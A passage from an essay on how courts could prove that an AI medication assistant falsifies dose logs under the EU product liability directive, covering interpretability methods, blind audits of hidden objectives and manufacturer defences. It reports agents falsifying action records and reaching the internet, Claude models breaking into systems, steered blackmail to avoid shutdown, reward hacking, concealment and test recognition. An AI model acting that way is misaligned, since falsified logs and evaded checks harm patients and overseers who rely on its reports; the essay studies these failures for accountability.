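In this case, agents falsified parts of the action record, while the investigators found no comparable interest in altering the reasoning. Action logs are therefore not always more reliable than reasoning text, even though software writes the logs and the model writes the text. A tablet dispenser is unlikely to have the access or ability to falsify its logs, but the expert should confirm that its model cannot write to the sensor log.

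### Corporate failure or misalignment?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the search for the agents' aims. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model and treats a matter for liability law as a technical mystery.

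OpenAI's own report contains much support for this. An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI paused its cyber tests in early July after an outage, then resumed them on 7 July, the day before the main events began. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

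But a corporate failure can also involve an unintended objective. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for getting round the limits of their environment, and that this behaviour became more common over one of the training runs. Its findings describe how a company's choices can produce an objective it did not want. A medication assistant rewarded for complete logs would be a smaller example. Under the directive, the manufacturer would be liable for a defective product whether the harm is attributed to the company's failure or the model's objective, so the patient has no reason to choose between the two explanations.

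Tucker and colleagues also object to the use of reasoning text, arguing that it reflects only what output is plausible given the training data and the context, and that nobody should infer intentions from it. They are right that reasoning text is not a person's testimony. They quote the UN panel's disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, then point to passages where the panel seems to forget this, such as one about agents that "willingly" took risks for the group.

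A model's reasoning text can be evidence of what drives its behaviour even if the model has no intentions. A barometer has no intentions, but its needle is evidence of air pressure because it moves when the pressure changes. Reasoning text is evidence in the same way if it changes when the cause of the behaviour changes. An expert can test whether this happens in a given model by editing the text and rerunning the model.

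### What a court-appointed expert would need

Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had written, but they could not change a sentence and see whether the attack still happened. OpenAI had locked the main model away after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it. A working copy of the right version of the model would be more useful to the patient's expert than thousands of extra pages of reasoning text.

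*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was limited to seven questions that the investigators had agreed on with OpenAI. These did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, which a court would also care about. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, adds that the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope. A court that appoints an expert should set the questions itself, and include whether any training penalty applied to the reasoning text.

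The choice of records can also affect the result. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours the most incriminating runs. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. To check whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the runs that had produced them, and concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. The patient's expert could similarly pick 100 dose entries at random and check whether the manufacturer has supplied the reasoning text for each.

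Even specialists struggle to read it all. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models process, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse them. It made errors, sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. An expert witness should use a model with no connection to the product.

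The expert should not depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free model use, and they praised its openness. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 original excerpts from the reasoning text, so they had to paraphrase others. The investigators stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators had influenced some of their drafting decisions. In the patient's case, both sides' experts should see the original wording, under a confidentiality order if necessary, because paraphrasing "the log has to be complete" as "the assistant considered the log" could remove the statement at issue.

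## What interpretability can show about an objective

Behavioural tests and reasoning text do not establish what inside the assistant causes the false entries. Interpretability methods examine the model's computation directly. As the model turns sensor readings into a log entry, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. An expert with access to the model can record these numbers, compare them between evenings and alter them while the model runs.

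Developers have growing reasons to use interpretability. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### Present, correlated or causal

An expert who says "we found a representation of the complete log" could have made any of three findings:

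- *Present.* The activations contain information about whether tonight's log is complete.
- *Correlated.* Some pattern in the activations is stronger on evenings when the assistant makes a false entry.
- *Causal.* Changing that pattern changes how often the assistant makes false entries.

The presence of the information proves very little, because an honest assistant also has to track whether the log is complete to know when to stop reminding the user. A correlation between the pattern and false entries can also mislead. Whenever a tablet stays in the drawer, the log is incomplete and a false entry is possible, so the two would tend to occur on the same evenings even if neither caused the other.

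### Testing for one concept with a probe

A probe is a small program that learns to predict one fact from a model's activations. To build one for the log, the expert would:

1. run the patient's version through 2,000 simulated evenings, half with a complete log and half with an incomplete one, and record the activations at one point in the model;
2. use 1,500 of the evenings to find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high when the log is incomplete and low when it is complete;
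3. test the weighted sum on the other 500 evenings.

Suppose the probe is right on 96 per cent of the test evenings. That suggests the information is present, but a flexible enough probe can learn almost anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends a control task with random labels. The expert could give each simulated household a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If this second probe scores 55 per cent, the 41-point difference is good evidence that the model encodes whether the log is complete. If it scores 93 per cent, the first probe's 96 per cent is only weak evidence of that.

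To look for a correlation, the expert compares the probe's output on evenings with false entries and evenings with honest ones, using only evenings when the tablet stayed in the drawer. To test for a cause, the expert removes what the probe detects and lets the model continue:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) × w

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and h · w means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The probe can no longer detect the information in the new list, h′. If false entries then fall from 80 in 100 runs to 10, the removed information probably helped to cause them. If they stay at 80, the model may still use the information, because it can store the same fact in more than one place. The removal can also accidentally damage other concepts, as Barez and colleagues warn.

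A probe can detect a behaviour very well without revealing its cause. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a model with a planted harmful behaviour, which was switched on by a trigger such as the year 2024 in the prompt. The researchers built a probe from simple pairs of examples, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. When given a triggered input and an ordinary one, the probe scored the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. But the two kinds of input produced very different activations, which may not happen with a fault that nobody planted.

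### Looking for concepts that nobody named

A probe finds only what the expert thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest other candidates. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. The expert reads the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "unfinished record". When the feature is active, that suggests the labeled concept is present. If the feature is more active on evenings with false entries than on similar evenings with honest ones, it correlates with the fault. To find out whether it causes the fault, the expert has to suppress it and count the false entries again.

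The last step is essential because labels can be wrong. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass. Using a related kind of dictionary, they found two active features that both seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect on the answer. The second feature was actually for the codes that web designers use for green. When the researchers asked for the code instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

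They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change a model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. It scored 0.355 when it had more information, including which later features each one influenced. The team describes these results as preliminary, but the results are a good reason to distrust an expert who presents a feature's label as proof that the feature caused a model's answer.

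A feature's failure to activate is also weak evidence that its concept is absent, because another feature may have absorbed some examples of that concept (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*). *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved method for reading out the concepts a model uses at intermediate stages. This method may help, but the work is also preliminary and concerns which concepts are present.

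The patient may benefit most from a comparison of the supplier's original model with the seller's version. Barez and colleagues describe a way to separate features that further training introduced from those that merely respond to new kinds of text. The expert first trains an autoencoder on the original model, then adjusts it in stages to the original model processing the seller's training data, the seller's model processing the original data, and the seller's model processing the seller's data. Features that appear only with the last combination probably came from the further training. If suppressing one of them also stops the false entries, the court has evidence that the seller's training created the fault.

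### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of components inside the model, and the connections between them, that an analyst proposes as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Analysts usually find one by swapping activations between two runs of the model.

Suppose the tablet is in the drawer on both of two evenings. On evening A the log is incomplete, and the assistant writes "taken" with a probability of 80 per cent. On evening B a carer has already closed the log, and the probability is 2 per cent. The expert runs evening B again, but replaces the activations of one component, k, with those from evening A. The effect of k is:

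effect(k) = P("taken" on B with k from A) − P("taken" on B)

If the probability rises from 2 to 45 per cent, the effect is 43 percentage points. The swap tests whether the component causes the change, whereas comparing its activations between the evenings would show only a correlation. The expert repeats the swap for every component, keeps those with large effects, and checks that the circuit fails if any of them is missing.

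According to Lan and colleagues, seemingly minor choices, such as which contrast case to use and how to measure the effect, can change which components seem important. Swapping in internal activity from the contrast case can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, making the measured effect spurious.

### Whether another analyst would agree

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had a standard task, which was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to switch off a component and how to score the result, and took every option from published software. One search method crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

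A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the AI Act. The statement gave the part of the model that was mainly responsible and roughly how many components were involved. Mahale then calculated the *flip rate*, the probability that two analyses chosen at random lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that lead to a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements. If six of ten analysts named the early layers and four named the late layers, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53 per cent.

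In the study, the flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many components in the early layers. The next most common, reached in 28.5 per cent, was that it came from a few components in the late layers. Two careful experts could therefore have filed contradictory accounts of the same model.

Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if the most common statement accounts for at least 1 − α of all defensible analyses, where α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even at the study's loosest tolerance, 20 per cent, the statement would have needed 80 per cent agreement, about twice what it reached.

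The choice that mattered most was how to score a circuit, but standardising it reduced the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate was 27.5 per cent, against 42.3 per cent for random circuits. The circuits therefore contained real information about the model, but not enough to satisfy the rule.

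Mahale studied only one small model on one task, and had planned a replication on a second model but not yet run it. The calculation also gives every combination equal weight, although a good expert would have reasons to prefer some, and just over half of the surviving analyses used the same scoring method. Mahale tested the stability of claims about where in the model a computation happens. The patient's expert would more likely testify that removing a certain pattern stops the false entries, and Mahale did not test claims of that kind.

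Published researchers also disagree. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a third that found both were partly right but not comparable because their methods differed.

### Changing the activations

The most useful experiment for the patient would be to remove a candidate pattern while the assistant runs and see whether the assistant still makes false entries. These invented results show why two comparisons are necessary.

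| Change to the activations | False entries in 100 runs with the tablet left in the drawer | Correct "taken" entries in 100 runs with the tablet swallowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 99 |
| Candidate pattern removed | 12 | 98 |
| Random pattern of the same size removed | 79 | 99 |

The random pattern shows that not just any disturbance to the model produces the improvement. The last column shows that the assistant can still log a dose. If correct entries had also fallen to 12, the expert would only have broken the logging function.

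Researchers have obtained similar results for behaviour that a commercial model already showed. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They attributed the errors to a feature connected with refusal, which drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Weakening that one feature brought accuracy back up to 93 per cent.

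Adding activity is less informative than removing it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid shutdown. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one feature made it blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. This shows that the feature can lead to blackmail, but not that desperation drives the unaltered model's behaviour. If the patient's expert could produce false entries only by adding activity, the manufacturer could fairly answer that the expert had created the fault.

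Interventions can also make a behavioural test more informative when the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. If the assistant can distinguish simulated evenings from real ones, the expert could try subtracting the corresponding pattern, and again subtract a random one for comparison.

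None of these successes is a complete explanation of a model, and leading teams have moved away from seeking one. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models' mechanisms but now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar change in 2025. A court should therefore not expect either side's expert to explain everything the assistant's model does.

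### Blind audits of planted objectives

Researchers who study a behaviour they already know about may overestimate their methods. In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another has to discover it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early example in 2025. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks's group gave a model a reward-hacking objective and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective.

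The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success does not show what they could have learned from the weights alone. In the patient's case, the training data might well help more than the weights, because an expert who learns that the manufacturer rewarded complete logs has a specific objective to test for.

An audit with four teams is also too small to compare methods, and people who already know the answer can't repeat it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

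The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour. In each audit, it questioned the model, used any additional tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit counted as a success if another AI model graded any guess as correct. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
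| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with another AI writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not require access to activations. Internal tools helped with some models. For those trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with an internal tool. With the stronger method, internal tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. The hardest models were trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment method, and with these, no tool improved on chat alone by more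 than 2.1 points.

The differences could be large for individual behaviours. In one model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had picked out features about regulation and criticism of government, which suggested what to ask. But two of the outside tools led the investigator to the scepticism in 15 audits. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite another blind test in which outside access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

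An investigator can also fail to understand the right evidence when a tool provides it. One planted behaviour was to write programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. This is similar to completing a log without getting the patient to take her tablet. The autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

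These percentages are not detection rates for the patient's case. Her expert would start with a known symptom and a specific suspicion, which makes the task much easier than guessing among everything a model might hide. A capable human, or a stronger AI model than Claude Haiku 4.5, might also use the same tools better. On the other hand, a court would not let an expert give ten answers and count the testimony as correct if one was right.

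### False alarms

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often a method reports one in a model that has none. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so an audit could count as successful even if it included nine of them.

Some results suggest that false alarms are a danger. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued them. Summaries from the separate automated audit also misled the investigator. In half of the audits where it read them, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries that it almost never raised otherwise, such as self-preservation. Barez and colleagues describe a more basic problem. A sufficiently complex method of matching a network's activations to a proposed explanation can succeed even when the network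 has random weights and has learned nothing.

To measure false alarms for the assistant, a neutral laboratory could train 40 copies of the supplier's original model, rewarding 20 for complete logs and 20 for entries that match what the simulated patient did. Neither reward is certain to produce the intended result, so the laboratory would have to test the copies' behaviour and replace any that turned out differently. The expert would then examine all 40 without knowing which reward each copy was trained on.

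Even if the expert never falsely reported a complete-log objective in the 20 clean copies, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean copies. That is probably too expensive for a claim about one seizure, although several claimants or a regulator could share the cost.

### Objectives that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The medication assistant could fall in between, because the seller's further training was narrow but nobody meant to plant a behaviour.

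Investigations of real incidents are the closest match to the patient's case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In the earlier *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company named two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also blamed its own operational security.

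Lindsey cites this assessment and Anthropic's later assessment of the AISI incident as examples of forensic work in which the interpretability team has invested heavily. Such work can test an explanation but cannot produce a detection rate, because investigators have no planted answer to check it against. Several investigators might agree on "motivated reasoning" and all be wrong. Error rates measured on planted objectives and detailed investigations of unplanted ones therefore have complementary weaknesses, and an expert in the patient's case would need to rely on both.

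Even finding the relevant records can be difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set containing the fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no further case of similar severity.

### What the expert should report

Interpretability has no agreed standards for evidence. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop them on a shared public platform, where anyone could add failed replications and criticisms to a published result. They warn against treating any standard as a definitive checklist or relying on it before people have tried it. Still, several existing proposals would be easy to apply to the patient's case.

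| Proposal | Source | Application to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Try the method where it should find nothing | Lan and colleagues | Run it on a model with random weights |
| Use the simplest adequate probe, and report the control task | Barez and colleagues | Give the score for random household labels beside the 96 per cent |
| Repeat the analysis with different data and random starting points | Barez and colleagues | Train the probe again on new simulated evenings |
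| Include unfavourable cases | Lan and colleagues | Report evenings when the pattern was strong but the entry was honest |
| Declare all defensible analyses, and report how many agree | Mahale | File 48 combinations of settings, and state that 40 lead to the same conclusion |

In the last example, 83 per cent of the analyses agree, which would pass Mahale's rule at a tolerance of 20 per cent but fail at 10 per cent. Mahale also wants a published program, not a language model, to translate the results into the final statement, because a language model's wording could vary for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

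### What an expert could defend today

An expert with results like the invented ones above could defend this statement: "In this version of the model, removing one pattern of activity reduced false entries from 80 to 12 in 100 runs, and removing a random pattern did not." The statement is specific and limited to the situations tested, and another expert with access to the model could repeat the experiment. The expert could also say that the model tracks whether the log is complete, but should add that an honest assistant would track this too.

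An expert who testifies that "this circuit is how the model decides what to log" claims too much, because a colleague using equally reasonable settings might find a different circuit. A manufacturer's expert would be just as wrong to conclude that a model has no unintended objective because an examination found none. In AuditBench, the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of audits, even with ten guesses per audit.

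One successful intervention is not enough to show that the assistant makes false entries because it pursues a complete log, which is the claim that matters most to the patient. The pattern might be part of a simple habit, such as writing "taken" whenever the log is still open at nine o'clock, and removing the pattern would stop the false entries in that case too. To distinguish a habit from an objective, the expert should give the assistant other ways to complete the log, such as copying the previous evening's entry or persuading a carer to confirm the dose. If the assistant switches between these methods when one is blocked, and removing the same pattern stops all of them, the pursuit of a complete log explains its behaviour much better than a collection of separate habits does.

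## How the manufacturer can answer

Even if test results and an experiment on the model's activations support the patient's case, the manufacturer can dispute her evidence and, under Article 10(5) of the European Union's directive, rebut any presumption she relies on. If the court still finds that a defect caused her seizure, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of the exemptions in Article 11, or argue for lower damages because she was partly at fault.

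### Rebutting a presumption

Each presumption has a basis, which the patient must establish, and a conclusion, which the court draws from it. The manufacturer can attack either.

| Presumption | Attack on the basis | Disproof of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Defect, because the company withheld evidence | The document was irrelevant, or the company did not have it | The assistant was as safe as the public may expect |
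| Defect, because the product broke a safety rule | The rule protects against a different risk | The breach made the assistant no less safe |
| Defect, because of an obvious malfunction | The malfunction was not obvious, or nobody could have foreseen such a use | Someone had tampered with the drawer |
| Causal link, because the damage is typical | Seizures are not typical of the proven defect | Something else caused this seizure, such as a high fever |
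| Defect or causal link, because proof is too difficult | Proof was not excessively difficult, or the defect or link is not likely | The assistant was safe, or something else caused the seizure |

In Germany, a party who opposes a legal presumption must prove the opposite, not just cast doubt on it. The government's notes to its bill, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297*, refer to this general rule. If the company withheld its sensor readings and the judge ends up thinking a defect is as likely as not, the patient wins on that point.

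A company that has breached a safety rule has few ways to answer, because a product that is less safe than the law requires is defective under Article 7(1). The company would have to show that the breach was harmless, for example because it had stored the required sensor readings on its own server instead of on the device.

The last presumption in the table works differently, because the company has to keep it from applying by showing that a defect is not likely. A judge who has heard both sides and still thinks a defect more likely than not cannot also be convinced that there was none. The German notes fit this reading, because they treat the rule as a lower standard of proof rather than a true presumption. Suppose the patient's evidence puts the chance of a defect at 65 per cent and the company's tests lower it to 45 per cent. If "likely" means more likely than not, the patient loses the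 benefit of the rule, and the company does not have to prove that the assistant was safe.

### Disproving the alleged objective

The manufacturer might prove that the model does not aim to produce a complete log. How much this helps depends on what else could explain the false entry.

The judge in the earlier example gave the complete-log objective a 40 per cent chance and split the rest equally between a mishandled drawer signal and a single, tolerable sensor error. If the judge rules out the objective, the chance of a defect falls from 70 to 50 per cent, which could decide the case.

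But suppose the patient's expert has recorded 80 false entries in 100 runs with a working sensor. A single sensor error cannot explain those entries. Even if the company disproved the unintended objective, it would show only that a different software fault made the assistant unsafe, and it would owe the same compensation.

### Clean tests and other causes

Before launch, the manufacturer ran 1,000 simulated evenings without a false entry. If the simulated user left the tablet in the drawer on only 50 of those evenings, the result is weak evidence of safety. It also does not contradict the patient's expert, who tested only evenings when the tablet stayed in the drawer.

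The company would do better to repeat the expert's test. If its engineers load the same version, follow the same plan and get 2 false entries instead of 80, the two set-ups must differ somewhere. The judge could have both experts run the test together, first checking for differences in the household memory and the system prompt.

Blaming the sensor is risky for the company, because proof that the sensor often misreads the drawer would establish a defect without any evidence about the AI model.

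Blaming causes outside the product gives the manufacturer only a limited defence. Under Article 13(1), the manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed, so it cannot deduct a share for a hacker who exploited a weakness in the assistant. The judge must also consider the foreseeable effects of other devices, such as a smart-home hub that sends the wrong signal. Under recital 17, a product that becomes unsafe when its internet connection fails may be defective, even though the manufacturer does not control the connection.

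The company may have a better argument if the patient's own words triggered the entry. Suppose the records show that she said "Stop asking, I've had it" at 21:03. The expert can rerun the assistant on that evening's records without the remark. If false entries fall from 80 in 100 runs to 3, the remark mattered, and the company can argue that the assistant only recorded what she reported.

The judge would still have to decide whether a safe assistant would accept such a report while its sensor showed a full compartment. Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as misuse caused by a lack of concentration. A company that sells a dispenser to people who forget their tablets can foresee that some will wrongly think they have taken them. Terms of use that exclude liability for such mistakes would not affect her claim, because Article 15 forbids such exclusions.

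### An expert who finds no objective inside the model

The manufacturer's expert might examine the model's activations and report no sign of a complete-log objective. The value of that report depends mainly on how often the method finds such an objective when there is one.

Suppose the expert examines 100 models that pursue a complete log and 100 that do not. The method detects the objective in 58 of the models that have it, which is the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, and wrongly reports it in 10 of those that do not. It finds nothing in the other 132 models, but 42 of them, or 32 per cent, have the objective. A judge who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a model had the objective should still think there is a 32 per cent chance if the expert finds nothing.

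The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates, with the same starting point and ten false alarms per 100 clean models.

| Detection rate | Chance that the model has the objective, after a negative finding |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 58% | 32% |
| 95% | 5% |

In the first row, the method gives a positive result equally often whether or not the model has an unintended objective, so a negative result is not evidence either way. An expert who does not know the detection rate cannot tell the court which row applies.

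The blind test with 40 retrained copies would measure this rate as well as false alarms. If the expert identifies nearly all the copies that pursue a complete log, a negative finding on the patient's version should carry weight. A second expert who uses the same tool and also finds nothing adds little, because the tool may miss the same thing twice.

### A defect that arose after the sale

The manufacturer must prove any exemption it claims under Article 11. Two of them have little relevance here. One protects a company that never put the product on the market, for instance because thieves took it from the factory. The other applies if the defect resulted from obeying the law, but a law requiring a dose log would not require false entries.

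Article 11(1)(c) exempts a company that shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. But Article 11(2) withdraws this exemption if the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update, a related digital service or a substantial modification, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), control includes being able to supply updates.

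This makes the exemption almost useless against a claim about an unintended objective. Any objective that training produced was already there at the time of sale unless the weights have changed since, and such changes normally come in updates that the company supplied or approved. Months of stored conversation might also have shifted the assistant's behaviour, but the memory function is part of the company's software.

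The exemption could still cover a drawer switch that corroded in a damp kitchen, or software that someone else added without the company's consent, such as an unapproved app, installed by the patient's nephew, that writes "taken" in the log at nine every evening. In its comments on the German bill, the Bundesrat objected that the wording seemed to make a manufacturer liable for later software faults whenever it still controlled the *product*. For that liability, the directive requires the *cause* of the defect to be within the manufacturer's control, and the nephew's app is not.

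### The model supplier's defence

If the patient also sues the company that supplied the original model, that company can use Article 11(1)(f), though the seller of the assistant cannot. The article protects the maker of a defective component if the defect in the finished product is attributable to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions.

The supplier's best evidence would be a comparison of how often its original model and the seller's version make false entries. If the original makes 2 in 100 runs and the seller's version makes 80, the seller's decision to score complete logs appears to be the cause. If the original already makes 75, the defence should fail. If it makes 30, the case would be harder, because Article 11(1)(f) does not specify whether the seller's design must be the only cause. The supplier could also succeed if its own engineers did the further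 training but followed the seller's written instruction that every evening must end with a complete log.

This dispute does not threaten the patient's compensation as long as the seller can pay, since the seller is liable for the whole product. The dispute may help her, because each company has a reason to produce evidence against the other. The seller can usually try to recover some of the money from the supplier, but Article 12(2) prevents this if the supplier was a small or very small firm when it released the software and the seller had waived that right by contract.

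### The state of scientific knowledge

Article 11(1)(e) exempts a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* describes it as one of the pillars of product liability law. However, an early study by the Fondazione Rosselli for the European Commission found that companies in Europe made rather little use of it.

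Under recital 52, the court considers the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not what the company itself knew. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the 1985 directive in much the same way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95) in 1997. A small dispenser company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its engineers had never heard of reward hacking. An unpublished method that existed only inside another firm's laboratory probably would not count against the company.

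The new directive also lets the court consider knowledge from the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, whereas under the old one only knowledge at the moment of sale mattered. According to the German notes, a company must keep following the science and, while it still has control, correct defects that become discoverable. If the patient buys her assistant in 2027 and it is still receiving updates when she has her seizure in 2029, the state of knowledge in 2029 would be decisive under the German approach.

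### If nobody can prove the objective, could anyone have found the defect?

The patient's own case seems to help the manufacturer make this defence. She may have told the court that the model's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Her expert had the weights, months of time and a known accident to investigate, and still could not say for certain that the model pursues a complete log. The manufacturer can argue that if experts cannot establish the objective at trial, they could not have discovered it before the sale, when nobody knew where to look. If the expert succeeds only with a method published after the seizure, the manufacturer can argue that this also shows the objective was not discoverable earlier.

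That argument treats the objective as the defect, but Article 11(1)(e) concerns whether anyone could discover the *defectiveness*, which Article 7 defines as a lack of safety. To discover that the assistant makes false entries, a tester only has to leave tablets in the drawer and read the log. If this produces 80 false entries in 100 runs, an afternoon of testing before launch would have revealed the danger. The tester would not have needed to know the cause, just as doctors can find that a drug harms patients long before they understand how.

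The patient can also say that proof is difficult without contradicting herself, because a defect can be very hard for a patient to prove and easy for a manufacturer to find. Article 10(4) concerns the difficulties of a claimant who sees the product from outside, whereas Article 11(1)(e) concerns what anyone could have discovered with the best accessible knowledge.

The company has a stronger case if the fault is rare. Suppose the assistant makes false entries only after six months of stored conversation and only if the user missed a dose the day before. Ordinary tests would probably miss this. The patient can reply that researchers had already documented this class of failure. Langosco and colleagues published the coin experiment in 2021, and by 2026 there were several detailed reports of commercial models that took improper shortcuts.

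Courts have refused the defence for known risks even when nobody could identify the dangerous item. *Comparison of civil liability for defective products* describes a British lawsuit by 114 people who caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions before screening began in September 1991. Doctors knew that some blood was infected but could not tell which. In 2001 the High Court in London held that the defence did not apply because the risk was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in 1995 about a mineral water bottle that burst because of an undetected crack.

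Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that French courts have also limited the defence. In a 2023 case about the diabetes drug Mediator, the Court of Cassation held that a producer that knows of a defect cannot rely on the defence. In September 2025, a court in Nanterre rejected it in a case about Depakine, an epilepsy medicine. The studies were not yet definitive when the doctor prescribed the drug, but a scientific signal already existed, so the risk was detectable.

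The manufacturer will object that an experiment with a video game is not a signal about a tablet dispenser. This objection has some force, because general research cannot show that this assistant has the fault, and the danger of infected blood was far more specific than the danger that a model may learn the wrong thing. But the research did show developers what kind of test to run, namely one in which the result they scored differs from the result they wanted. For a company that scored complete logs, an obvious choice was to test the assistant where a log could be complete without the result the company wanted.

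The defence that nobody could have discovered the fault is most credible when a hidden fault causes injury soon after launch. For example, an assistant might behave well in every simulation because it recognises simulations, then injure someone before any customer has complained. If complaints have already arrived from 12 homes, the company can hardly claim that the fault was undiscoverable. If the experts disagree about whether the best available tests would have found the fault, the defence may fail because the company has the burden of proof.

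### Countries that exclude the knowledge defence

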